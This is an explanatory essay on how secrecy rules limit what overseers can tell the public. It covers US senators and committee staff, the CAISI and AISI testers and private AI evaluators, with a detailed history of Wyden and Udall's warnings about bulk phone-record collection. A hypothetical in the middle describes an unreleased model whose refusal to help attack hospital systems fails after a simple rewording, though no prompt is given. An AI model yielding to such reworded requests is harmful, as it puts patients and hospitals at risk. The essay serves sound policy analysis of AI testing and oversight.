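# What overseers can do when secrecy rules stop them from warning the public

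## Who is bound to secrecy, by what rules, and at what cost

An overseer is a person or body given confidential access to an organisation's activities in order to check them, usually on condition of silence. Legislators who supervise intelligence agencies are barred from repeating what the agencies show them, and testers who examine an unreleased AI model accept similar terms from its developer. This arrangement causes little trouble while the overseer finds nothing wrong or can get a fault fixed privately. It fails when the overseer finds a danger that the organisation will not remove, because the overseer is not allowed to warn the people at risk.

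The best-documented case is that of Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two members of the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. From 2011 they warned that the government had adopted a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. They could not tell the public that this interpretation allowed the government to collect Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215, the law's provision on business records.

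The government bodies that test AI models are a newer case. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers work under terms that give developers, and lately the government itself, a say over what the testers publish.

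### The right to see and the right to tell

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret. In the United States, the agency where the information originates assigns it one of three levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Disclosing "Confidential" information would cause damage to national security, disclosing "Secret" information would cause serious damage, and disclosing "Top Secret" information would cause exceptionally grave damage. The levels account for the harm of disclosing information but not the harm of withholding it, and the agency that assigns the level may be the one under scrutiny.

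A security clearance is an official decision that a person may see information up to a given classification level. To see a particular item, the holder also needs an official reason, called a "need to know". A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the person who signs it to reveal specified information. It binds only that person, whereas a classification marking applies to the information no matter who holds it. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that a company protects by keeping it from rivals, such as its method for training a model. Publication review gives the overseen party the right to read a report before it is published and to ask for changes or, in stronger versions, to require them.

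Any of these devices can restrict what an overseer says without limiting what the overseer sees. The Intelligence Committee's Rule 9.4 gives every member access at all times to all papers that the committee receives from any source, but Rule 9.7 forbids members to pass the contents to outsiders, even as a summary.

### A senator on the Intelligence Committee

Members of the House of Representatives have had to swear a secrecy oath in every Congress since the 104th, which began in 1995, but neither the Senate nor its committees require one, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A senator's duty of secrecy comes instead from rules the Senate wrote for itself.

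The secrecy rules for members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence are based on Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee in 1976 and is reprinted in an appendix to its *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence*. Section 8 of the resolution bars members from disclosing information whose release requires a committee vote until the committee has held that vote. The committee's rules for the current Congress, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), bar members from disclosing classified material "in whole or in part or by way of summary". The same ban covers "committee sensitive" material, which includes anything discussed in a closed session, even if it is unclassified.

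A senator needs no one's approval to tell executive branch officials, members and staff of the House intelligence committee, or members and staff of the Senate. Each recipient must hold a suitable clearance or have access by virtue of office, and must need the information for an official purpose. The senator must also be doing routine legislative or oversight work at the time. The chairman and vice chairman must approve any other recipient, and if the material is classified, they can approve only people with clearances and a need to know. Telling the public requires the formal procedure in section 8.

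The resolution gives a senator little room, at best, to expose unlawful intelligence activities. Section 8(c) protects information about "lawful intelligence activities", which might imply that information about unlawful ones is unprotected. But the ban in section 8(a) makes no distinction between the two, Rule 9.7 has no exception for illegality, and Rule 9.8 makes any breach of Rule 9.7 grounds for referral to the Select Committee on Ethics. Whether a programme is lawful is also often the point in dispute. In 2011, Wyden was troubled by an official interpretation under which the government's conduct was legal.

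The Ethics Committee must investigate unauthorised disclosures. If it finds a significant breach, it reports to the full Senate and recommends a penalty such as censure, removal from committee membership or expulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Ethics* (2017) explains that the committee can only recommend because the Constitution leaves the punishment of members to each chamber. Censure is the mildest of the three penalties, since a censured senator does not automatically lose any rights or privileges (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Removal from the committee is a heavier penalty for an overseer because it ends the access that made the warning possible. The Constitution also bars prosecution for a speech in the chamber, so the sanction for words spoken there is the Senate's own discipline.

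### A cleared member of staff

Committee staff, who read most of the documents on senators' behalf, have much less protection. Section 6 of the resolution requires them to have a clearance and agree in writing, under oath, to obey the security rules during and after the job before they can see anything classified. The committee's rules also make signing an NDA a condition of employment. Rule 10.5 extends beyond secrets and bars staff from discussing "either the substance or procedure" of the committee's work with outsiders, during or after their employment, except as the committee directs. Former employees asked to testify about such information must notify the committee.

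If an employee breaks these rules, the committee can dismiss them immediately and withdraw its sponsorship of their security clearance. Losing the clearance can end a career in intelligence oversight. The Office of Senate Security investigates suspected violations. For unintentional ones, it can recommend penalties ranging from a written reprimand to dismissal, or refer the matter to the Ethics Committee. After a significant breach, the Ethics Committee can recommend punishment for contempt.

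Staff also face the criminal law without a senator's immunity. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, explain that no single statute criminalises all unauthorised disclosure of protected government information, so the charge depends on the kind of secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) lists civil and administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. Section 798 of Title 18 of the US Code covers secrets about communications surveillance, the kind that Wyden and Udall held. The law firm Combs Waterkotte gives the maximum sentence as ten years in prison and notes that prosecutors need not prove actual harm. Section 798 has an exception for information furnished to a congressional committee on lawful demand, which protects an agency employee who answers the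 committee but not a committee employee who tells the public.

Secrecy also limits how many people can advise an overseer. A senator's personal office may ordinarily have no more than two cleared staff, and nobody may discuss information above the Secret level there. Each Intelligence Committee member also has one designated representative on the committee's staff. A senator who suspects that a classified legal opinion is wrong cannot show it to a law professor unless the committee's leaders agree and the professor has a clearance.

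### A government AI tester

CAISI's employees are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act binds them whether or not anyone has classified what they learn. The Act is section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It forbids federal officers and employees to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", information they learned through their work that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work or apparatus. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and "shall be removed from office or employment".

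The section's wording is broad enough that it may cover test results. A CAISI employee who revealed how a developer filters dangerous requests would plainly be disclosing a process. It is less clear whether a bare result, such as the fact that a model failed a safety test, "concerns or relates to" the developer's operations, but an employee facing prison and certain dismissal has good reason to assume that it does. The section also does not require proof of damage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors, includes among the things to prove that the defendant was an officer or employee and disclosed confidential information.

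CAISI's agreements with developers add their own terms on confidentiality and publication. The agreements announced in May 2026 also support testing in classified environments. An employee who tests a model there is also bound by the clearance rules and the leak statutes.

In Britain the corresponding statute is the Official Secrets Act 1989. AISI's employees are civil servants in a government department, which makes them "Crown servants" under section 12. A Crown servant commits an offence by making a damaging disclosure, without lawful authority, of information about security or intelligence, defence or international relations. The Act defines damage separately for each category, and a disclosure that is only likely to cause damage also counts. Section 4 also makes it an offence to disclose information when doing so results in a crime or would be likely to. This provision may be the most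 relevant to AI testers, since publishing a method for making a model plan an attack could fall under it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Most prosecutions in England and Wales need the Attorney General's consent, but those in the crime-related category need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

Ministers can put a person under stricter secrecy rules by serving a written notice, if the person's work is connected with the security and intelligence services. Someone under notice commits an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence, whether or not the disclosure is damaging. The offence also covers statements that merely purport to be such disclosures, so a coded hint could carry the same legal risk as a leak.

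Commercial secrets are not among the Act's protected categories, so a tester who revealed an unreleased model's exam scores, with no bearing on defence, intelligence or crime, would be hard to prosecute under it. This is the largest difference from American law, under which revealing a trade secret is enough for a criminal charge. The British tester would still breach the Civil Service Code, which forbids civil servants to disclose official information without authority, and any confidentiality terms that AISI had agreed with the developer, and would probably lose their job. The British Act also covers anyone who "is or has been" a Crown servant, whereas section 1905 does not mention former employees.

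A defendant under the British Act can argue that they did not know the information was protected or harmful, or that they honestly and reasonably believed they had authority to disclose it. The Act has no defence that the public needed to know. Courts do impose prison terms. According to Oxford University Press material for a law textbook, a man named Keogh received six months in 2007 for leaking a memo.

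### A private evaluator

Third-party evaluators are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test developers' models or practices. They are generally bound to secrecy only by contract. The developer can sue in the civil courts for damages after a breach, or ask a judge for an injunction, an order that stops publication in advance. Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, though stealing a trade secret can be.

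The heavier penalty is commercial. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and if an evaluator publishes against one company's wishes, the others may stop inviting it to evaluate theirs. That would harm the evaluator's colleagues and limit its future work, including work it would have been free to publish.

The secrecy rules that bind an evaluator depend on the client. In Britain, a private firm that supplies services to a minister's department becomes a "government contractor" under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, and its employees are subject to the same offences as civil servants for information they gain through that work. A consultant to the Senate Intelligence Committee must take the same written oath as the committee's employees. Section 1905 covers employees of private organisations whom a federal agency has taken on under a formal exchange programme.

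| Person | What binds them | Who enforces it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senator on the Intelligence Committee | Senate Resolution 400, section 8; committee Rule 9.7 | The Ethics Committee investigates; the full Senate decides | Censure, loss of the committee seat, expulsion |
| Cleared committee employee | Written oath and NDA; Rules 9.7 and 10.5; criminal statutes on classified information | The committee, Senate Security, the Ethics Committee, federal prosecutors | Dismissal, loss of clearance, contempt, prison (up to ten years under section 798) |
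| CAISI employee | Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905); agreement with the developer; classification where it applies | Federal prosecutors; the Commerce Department | Fine, up to one year in prison, mandatory removal; more if the information is classified |
| AISI employee | *Official Secrets Act 1989*; Civil Service Code; commercial confidentiality | Prosecutors, usually with the Attorney General's consent; the department | Up to two years in prison, a fine, dismissal |
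| Private evaluator | Contract with the developer | The developer, through the civil courts | Injunction, damages, loss of future access |

People who know the same secret can face different penalties for revealing it. A senator who speaks in the Senate chamber cannot go to prison for repeating a sentence from a briefing, but an aide who attended the same briefing and repeats the same sentence can.

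### Why the secrets exist

Most of these rules protect something worth protecting, as the critics of secrecy in the surveillance case conceded. In a May 2011 speech, which his office published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), Wyden called it entirely legitimate for agencies to keep some information secret. He accepted that generals shouldn't be expected to discuss every troop movement in public, and that methods of collecting intelligence often work better when their specifics stay hidden. Targets who learn how an agency monitors their communications can switch to another method.

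AI testing has a similar problem. Developers often send models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the underlying system can do. A full account of such a test could tell an attacker which requests succeed, and if a model already on the market has the same weakness, the account would be public before the weakness was fixed. Tests for biological or chemical misuse are even harder to publish safely, because the questions and marking scheme can contain information that would help someone make a weapon. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding paper from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, since these require "access to very sensitive knowledge".

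Developers have real reasons to protect trade secrets, even though public safety has a stronger moral claim. A developer that submits a model months before release shows the tester what the model can do and roughly when it will come out, and rivals would pay for either piece of information. The UK department observes that competition law and intellectual property concerns already limit what firms tell one another, and it proposed that AISI act as a trusted intermediary. AISI would soon lose that role if it disclosed what firms told it in confidence.

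Overseers also risk losing access to models. The risk is serious for AISI, which cannot compel companies to hand over models and so depends on them to do so willingly. Its founding paper describes information-sharing as voluntary, and adds that the institute is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

The same argument is weaker for the Intelligence Committee, which can issue subpoenas and whose founding resolution ties the intelligence agencies' funding to prior authorisation by Congress. It still applies to some extent, because the Congressional Research Service describes executive-branch secrets as hard for Congress to obtain, and for the most sensitive covert operations the executive can notify eight congressional leaders instead of the full committees. If a committee had a reputation for leaks, officials would have a reason to use that route more often.

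It is harder to settle how much secrecy these reasons justify. Wyden thought agencies could hide their methods, but that the law must always be public. He reported that some government lawyers disagreed, arguing that secret interpretations of the law stop adversaries from learning what the agencies are allowed to do. He answered that by the same logic every surveillance law should be secret. He also said that officials had guarded the warrantless wiretapping programme of the years after 2001 so closely that useful intelligence from it sometimes did not reach people who could have acted on it.

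His line applies only partly to AI testing. For safety, a tester usually has to withhold the exploit, the pathogen detail or the training method, and can say "this model's safeguards do not work" without revealing any of them. But sometimes the conclusion gives away the detail, as when announcing that a model has found a flaw in a particular product tells attackers where to look. A rule that protected only details would be safe in the first case but dangerous in the second, which is one reason the people who write these rules prefer to cover everything and grant exceptions.

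### One finding, four people

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The model refuses to help with attacks on hospitals, but after a simple rewording of the request it produces working attacks on a widely used patient-records system. A CAISI employee discovers this in a classified test, and the government marks the result Secret. Officials brief the Senate Intelligence Committee in a closed session attended by one senator and one committee employee. An analyst at a private evaluator, working under contract for the developer and with no access to government material, finds the same weakness. None of these four people may lawfully call a hospital and describe the weakness.

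The senator has the most freedom to act. She can discuss the finding with cleared colleagues and press cleared officials at the Commerce Department to act without anyone's approval, as long as they need to know. She can also request a committee vote on making the finding public, and the committee must then meet to vote within five days. She can use public facts to argue to reporters that developers should not release models before independent testing. If she adds that a forthcoming model has just failed such a test, she discloses the contents of a classified briefing, even if only in summary.

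The committee employee can brief the senator and draft questions for the agency. Rule 9.7 lets both staff and members speak to cleared officials during routine oversight work. He cannot confirm to a journalist that the committee is looking into the matter, because he is barred from discussing the committee's procedure as well as the substance of its work.

The CAISI employee can report to her superiors and to cleared evaluators from other agencies who have a need to know. Telling the developer about a fault in its product is close to the purpose of the testing, since NIST says the agreements are meant to drive voluntary improvements, but the developer's staff would need clearances while the result stays Secret. Even if the result were declassified, the Trade Secrets Act would still apply to whatever it reveals about the developer's processes or operations, so she would also need legal authority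 to publish it. For now, she can publicly repeat what NIST has already announced.

A British tester with the same result would face different risks. Publishing the rewording trick could bring a prosecution under section 4 of the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, because it would be likely to lead to crimes. Saying only that the model is not ready for release would be much harder to prosecute under the Act, but the tester would probably still lose the job.

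The analyst at the private evaluator holds no classified information, and what she may say depends on her contract. She can tell the developer everything and urge it to delay. If the contract keeps only the developer's technical details confidential, she may be free to publish her conclusion that the safeguards fail. If it keeps all results confidential, or requires the developer's consent to publication, she must wait for that consent, and the developer can ask a court to enforce the contract. Her employer may stop her first, because it hopes to test the developer's next model.

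## How Wyden and Udall warned about a secret they could not describe

Ron Wyden was in roughly the position of the senator in that example for six years. He recounted in the Congressional Record's *Ending Bulk Collection of Phone Records* (2013) that he and fellow Intelligence Committee member Russ Feingold learned in 2007 that the government was using the Patriot Act to justify collecting Americans' records in bulk. The public did not find out until June 2013. The two senators first sent classified letters asking officials to publish their interpretation of the law. Officials refused, and in 2009 the senators started warning colleagues and the public that people were not getting the full story. Mark Udall had taken Feingold's place on the committee by the spring of 2011, when the best-known warnings began.

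The secrecy rules allowed Wyden and Udall to say little in public. Wyden later said that the rules "don't let a member of the committee tap the truth out in Morse Code", and that he followed them to keep his seat.

### What Section 215 said and how the court read it

Section 215 allowed the FBI to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, to order a business to hand over "any tangible things", including its records. The court rules on US intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret, and at the time it heard only from the government. The FBI had to show "reasonable grounds to believe" that the items were "relevant to an authorized investigation", such as one to protect against international terrorism. The blogger Marcy Wheeler printed the wording in emptywheel's *The Changes Wyden/Udall Wanted to Section 215* (2011). Items were "presumptively relevant" if they pertained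 to a foreign power, to a suspected agent under investigation, or to someone in contact with such an agent. A link to a suspect made an application easier, but the text did not require such a link.

The government was using the provision far more broadly than most readers would expect. They would take this to mean that agents investigating a suspect could obtain that person's phone records, and perhaps those of the people he called. In February 2011 the Department of Justice (2011) sent the intelligence committees a Top Secret briefing paper, since declassified with deletions. According to the paper, court orders required phone companies to hand over records of "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, received details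 such as the numbers at both ends and the date, time and duration of each call, but not what people said. Each order generally lasted 90 days, and the court kept renewing them. The Director of National Intelligence (2013) later told Wyden that the NSA had begun obtaining these records in May 2006.

The legal argument depended on the meaning of "relevant". Investigators cannot tell in advance which phone company records will be of a terrorist's calls. When they identify a suspicious number, they also want to trace its earlier contacts, and the Justice Department argued that they would lose some of those connections if collection started only then. It concluded that the NSA needed the records in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed. In its *Amended Memorandum Opinion* (2013), Judge Claire Eagan held that bulk records met the relevance standard because the relevant records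 would be among them, according to a summary by Georgetown Law. The government pointed to lawsuits and criminal investigations, where judges sometimes let one side demand a large body of documents to find the few that matter.

Under this reading, the main safeguard came after collection. Analysts could search the database only with a number for which they had "reasonable articulable suspicion" of a link to a foreign power listed in the court's order, and the NSA could keep the records for five years. But Section 215 applies its relevance test when the government obtains records, and under the court's reading that test excluded little, because almost any large enough collection of phone records will contain a few that are relevant to some terrorism investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, later added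 an objection in a passage reprinted in Techdirt's *Civil Liberties Board Completely Destroys Arguments* (2014). The law required relevance to "an" authorised investigation, which the board took to mean a specific, identified one.

Little in the public record contradicted the narrower reading. The government used Section 215 fewer than 100 times in 2010, according to International Business Times' *Patriot Act Extension*, but a single order could cover all of a phone company's customers. Officials also compared Section 215 to a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence in a criminal case. Benton Institute's *Lawmakers say Administration's lack of candor on surveillance weakens oversight* reported that some lawmakers later said such a comparison had led them to believe collection was case by case.

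### The amendment and the speeches of May 2011

Section 215 was due to expire in May 2011, along with two other surveillance powers. On 24 May Wyden and Udall, joined by Jeff Merkley and Tom Udall, filed an amendment to the bill to extend all three until June 2015. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011), gave the Attorney General 60 days to publish the legal basis for the activities described in a secret report that the intelligence committees had received on 2 February 2011. The published version had to explain the government's official interpretation of surveillance law in full, without describing any programme.

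Anyone who read the amendment learned that a secret report existed, when the committees received it, and that it dealt with the expiring powers. The senators left out the report's title, "Report on the National Security Agency's Bulk Collection Programs for USA PATRIOT Act Reauthorization", which would have revealed the agency and the method.

The senators' second proposal revealed more about the secret. It would change Section 215 to require that records be both relevant to an investigation and connected to a foreign power, a suspected agent or an agent's contacts. Wheeler saw that this would make the provision "useless for bulk collection", and concluded that such amendments kept failing for that reason.

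On 26 May Wyden gave his best-known warning. He told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". According to the text his office released, he said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and many members of Congress had not read "the one that matters".

He then described four earlier scandals: the CIA's monitoring of American citizens, an NSA telegram programme called Project SHAMROCK, the secret arms sales of the Iran-Contra affair, and the warrantless wiretapping after the 2001 attacks. In hindsight, SHAMROCK is the closest match. Government agents told telegraph companies that they would read only telegrams related to foreign intelligence targets, but the programme grew until NSA analysts sometimes reviewed 150,000 telegrams a month. Wyden prefaced the list by saying he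 was not claiming that any of these activities were still happening, so listeners had no particular reason to single out SHAMROCK.

The examples may even have misled people. In all four cases, executive branch officials had acted without court approval, and Wyden told the Senate that the executive branch was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. A listener could easily have concluded that officials were bypassing the courts again, but the FISA court had approved the phone programme. The senators did not make the court's role clear until they wrote to the Attorney General.

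Merkley came closest to naming the legal device. He was not on the Intelligence Committee, but he had attended a private meeting about the issue the night before. In the *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), printed in the Congressional Record, he pointed out that the law gave the government access to records "relevant to an investigation". He called the term "quite broad and expansive" and asked what happened when officials interpreted it in secret. Someone who read his remark alongside the proposed rewrite of Section 215 could have identified the provision and the disputed word, and had a good idea of what the government was doing with it.

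The disclosure amendment never came to a vote. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, promised hearings, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, said he would try to give the senators a floor vote before 30 September if the hearings did not settle the matter. Wyden then withdrew the amendment "for the time being". The proposal to narrow Section 215 did not get a vote either. The same day, the Senate passed the extension by 72 to 23 and the House by 250 to 153.

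### What outsiders guessed

Outsiders immediately began trying to decode the speeches. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, correctly guessed that the government was collecting "masses of phone records for some sort of data mining". He told International Business Times that each year the FBI issued about 25,000 national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, yet Udall seemed more worried about fewer than 100 uses of Section 215. That would make sense if each use covered an enormous number of people.

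Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also suspected mass collection, but thought the government might be tracking people's locations. He theorised that it combined Section 215 with its power to use pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials and can help locate a mobile phone. Wyden had recently drafted a bill to limit location tracking, which seemed to support the theory. Sanchez was right that the NSA used pen-register powers in bulk, but the briefing paper shows that it used them for a separate programme that collected email records, such as the addresses of senders and recipients.

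Wheeler, too, suggested that the government might want a database of everyone's mobile phone locations. She had worked out the scale of the collection and its legal mechanism from the amendment's text, but not the type of record. The briefing paper's list of fields for the phone programme does not include a caller's location.

All three had reasoned well from very little, but they had no proof. Bankston himself said that anyone discussing specifics was "speculating without any knowledge". The hints gave specialists a good hypothesis, but ordinary voters had no way to tell which theory, if either, was true: the one about phone records or the one about phone locations.

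### The letters to the Attorney General

At an open hearing in July 2011, Wyden asked Matthew Olsen, then the NSA's top lawyer, whether important parts of surveillance law had been subject to secret legal interpretations. Olsen said they had, and indicated that some were in FISA court documents, according to *Secret Law* (2012), a timeline from Wyden's office. The senators could now quote his public answer and refer to the court's role without disclosing anything secret.

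Wyden and Udall gave their warning on 21 September in a letter to Attorney General Eric Holder, which Holan (2013) reprints in *In Context*. They accused Justice Department officials of misleading the public by comparing Section 215 to grand jury subpoenas and by claiming that it was "not a secret law". They revealed that classified FISA court opinions contained significant interpretations of the Patriot Act, and that the government did not interpret Section 215 the way it interpreted subpoena powers. The senators could not say what the difference was. But a subpoena can already demand a wide range of records in a particular case, so a reader could infer that the government read Section 215 as reaching beyond particular cases. Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* concluded that a secret court ruling allowed the government to "spy on a ton of people", which was correct but incomplete.

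Ronald Weich, an assistant attorney general who had also sent Congress the classified briefing paper, replied for the Justice Department in October. In a letter that NPR obtained, he denied that the government was operating under "secret law". He argued that a court had authorised the activities under a public statute, and that Congress had renewed the statute by large margins with detailed knowledge of its classified uses.

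Weich also defended the comparison with subpoenas. He said a court will uphold a challenged subpoena unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the category of information sought will produce something relevant. To a reader after 2013, this standard comes close to the secret interpretation, because it tests the relevance of a whole category rather than of each record. In 2011 no outsider could tell that the category might be nearly every phone call in the country. Weich conceded that the "factual context" could differ from that of ordinary criminal matters, but *DOJ* (2011), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, objected that the government was hiding exactly that context.

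By March 2012 the *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the government's reading of Section 215, and the Justice Department had asked a judge to dismiss the cases. Wyden and Udall wrote to Holder again. They said most Americans would be "stunned to learn the details" of how secret court opinions interpreted Section 215, and complained that a process set up in 2009 to release FISA court opinions had not released any.

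The letter's most revealing passage concerned an "intelligence collection operation" that the Justice Department had mentioned in court. The senators wrote that they had at first accepted officials' claims about the operation's importance but had grown "increasingly skeptical" of its value. Readers could now tell that Section 215 supported a particular operation and that two senators with access to the evidence doubted it was useful. Their doubt came partly from pressing officials privately about the email programme, but they gave their reasons only in classified correspondence. Wyden said in 2013 that the department had never responded to the letter.

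### The question to James Clapper

In 2012 General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a technology convention that it was "absolutely false" that the agency had "millions or hundreds of millions of dossiers on people". Wyden and Udall wrote to him on 10 October to ask whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. They kept the numbers from his denial but asked about data instead of "dossiers", a word he could define narrowly.

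Wyden put almost the same question to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at an open hearing on 12 March 2013. Clapper answered "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he said "Not wittingly", and added that the NSA might collect some data inadvertently. The answer was false, since the agency had been deliberately collecting Americans' phone records in bulk for almost seven years. *Lawmakers say administration's lack of candor on surveillance weakens oversight* (Wallsten, 2013) called the answer the latest example in what lawmakers described as a pattern of misleading testimony.

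People who had followed the earlier warnings had reason to be suspicious, because Wyden had seen the classified evidence and had asked about a specific scale of collection. Everyone else heard the country's most senior intelligence official deny collection on that scale. The false denial went on the public record, and Wyden could not correct it without disclosing the programme. He later told NPR that intelligence leaders had "said one thing in public and done quite another in private" (WGBH, *The Challenge of Keeping Tabs on the NSA's Secretive Work*, 2014).

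### What the leak confirmed

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order, which Judge Roger Vinson had signed in April under Section 215, directed Verizon, a large phone company, to give the NSA its phone records daily. Holan published the senators' two letters in full the next day because the order had made them newly relevant.

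The order confirmed what the senators had been allowed to say: the provision was Section 215, the FISA court had approved the interpretation, and the public text gave little sign of it. The order also showed that the government wanted phone records, which settled the question on which Sanchez and Wheeler had disagreed with Bankston. In their warnings, the senators had not mentioned the NSA's compliance with the court's limits. In July Clapper acknowledged in a letter to senators that the government had violated court orders on the phone records, and Wyden said the violations were more serious than officials had admitted.

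### Whether other members of Congress could have known

Defenders of the programme replied that Congress had been told. The White House counted 35 times that officials had discussed these issues with Congress, according to the Daily Herald's *Lawmakers say obstacles limit oversight of NSA surveillance*. The Justice Department argued that every member had been offered information about bulk collection before Congress renewed the law.

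Its main evidence was a briefing paper from December 2009 and an updated version from February 2011. Members could read the 2011 paper only in a committee's secure office, for a limited time and with committee staff present. They could not copy it or take their notes away. The intelligence committees invited other members to read the 2009 paper in letters dated 23 and 24 February 2010, which emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Invitation to Dance* (2013) lists. A renewal followed that same month, so members had at most a few days to read the paper beforehand.

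In 2011 the House and Senate handled the paper differently. The administration said the Senate committee had offered it to every senator but, as Wallsten (2013) noticed, did not mention the House. The House Intelligence Committee had decided not to share the paper with all members, according to International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. Representatives first elected in 2010 had therefore seen neither version when they voted. In a statement printed in emptywheel's *Mike Rogers Says 4 Briefings Recently Makes Up for Withholding Information* (2013), Mike Rogers, the committee's chairman, answered that he had hosted classified briefings before the vote.

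The evidence on how many members read the papers is anecdotal. In March 2012 Wyden and Udall wrote that they could "state with confidence" that most of their colleagues were unfamiliar with the classified documents, because most had no staff cleared to read them. Rogers complained that some members skipped briefings on the bulk programme. Both accounts suggest that few members knew the details, though Rogers and the senators disagreed about whether the members or the secrecy was to blame.

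This dispute mattered legally because when Congress renews a law after learning how officials and courts interpret it, judges may presume that Congress approved the interpretation. Eagan (2013) found that this doctrine "strongly supported, if not required" her decision to allow bulk collection. But the doctrine assumes that legislators know the interpretation and can change it if they disagree. According to the Daily Herald, Representative Jerrold Nadler, who had attended several briefings, told reporters that legislators could not change it because nobody can win political support for changing a law without being able to explain why.

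The defenders' argument is strongest against the senators who voted for the extension. Wyden had told the chamber that a secret interpretation existed, and he and Udall had invited colleagues to secure rooms to hear about it. Some accepted and joined them in voting no. Any senator who voted for the extension without finding out what the warning meant had chosen to do so. The argument is weaker against new House members, who had never been offered the paper.

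### From the leak to the 2015 reform

The politics changed within weeks. In July 2013 more than 200 House members voted for a measure to halt the bulk collection, which was narrowly rejected. President Obama then invited both the programme's supporters and its critics, including Wyden and Udall, to the Oval Office, according to AP's *Surveillance critics face Obama*.

Officials defended the programme by saying NSA surveillance had helped disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. Udall objected that they were combining the phone records programme with the surveillance of foreigners' internet communications under a different provision, Section 702. Wyden said officials could point to only two cases in which the phone records had provided useful information about someone involved in terrorism. One involved four men in California who sent money to a militant group in Somalia, and the other involved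 an accomplice in a plot that the authorities had already disrupted. He said the government already had enough evidence in both cases to get an individual court order.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) reached a similar conclusion. Leahy (2014), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted a passage in which the board said it had not found "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote dissents (Free Government Information). The board's finding supports the doubts that Wyden and Udall expressed in March 2012, when they could not give their evidence.

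In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the ACLU, that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 by requiring each request to use a "specific selection term", such as a person or a phone number. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the FISA court's approval to query them. The Act also required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release, and let the court hear from independent lawyers in important cases.

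Much of this matched what the senators had asked for in July 2013. Udall had proposed that the NSA query the phone companies directly, and Wyden had called for the court to publish its significant rulings and hear from a permanent public advocate. The independent lawyers were weaker than the advocate he wanted, because the court decides when to invite them. The requirement on opinions had nearly the same purpose as the amendment Wyden had withdrawn in 2011.

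### Whether the warnings made a difference

Lee Hamilton, a former member of the House Intelligence Committee, thought that private pressure from sceptics like Wyden had not been enough to make the programme public: "It took a leaker to do it." The timing supports him. Wyden had the same information and made much the same arguments before and after June 2013. The main change was that the leak let the public read a court order. Before the leak, Congress renewed the law by a wide margin and the government released no FISA court opinions on it. Within three months of the leak, officials had declassified the briefing papers, the House had almost voted to end the programme, and Judge Eagan had asked for her opinion to be published.

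The warnings did prompt some people to act before the leak. In its request for records about Section 215, the ACLU cited the senators' allegations as the reason it needed the documents urgently. In *FOIA and the Question of Secret Law*, the blogger Dissent (2011) noted that the ACLU sued in October 2011 and that Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* sued for a classified report to Congress "pertaining to intelligence collection authorities". The senators' amendment had used the same phrase to describe the February report. In October 2012 the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a research and advocacy group, quoted the senators' "stunned" warning when it urged the oversight board to make Section 215 its first investigation, but the board took up the subject only after the leak.

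These efforts did not expose the programme, but because of them, lawyers and journalists already knew which provision to examine when the order leaked. Legislators also had a head start, since the bill that Wyden and Udall introduced in 2013 used language they had proposed in 2011. The warnings probably sped up the response and helped shape the reform, but there is little sign that they would have ended the programme without the leak. The ACLU's successful lawsuit, for example, depended on the leak. To challenge the collection itself, the ACLU had to show that the government was taking its records, and it could do that only because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order named Verizon.

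Wyden may also have influenced Snowden, who later described Clapper's false answer to Wyden's March 2013 question as a breaking point. The question may have contributed to the leak, but it was probably not the main cause, since Snowden had already contacted journalists by January.

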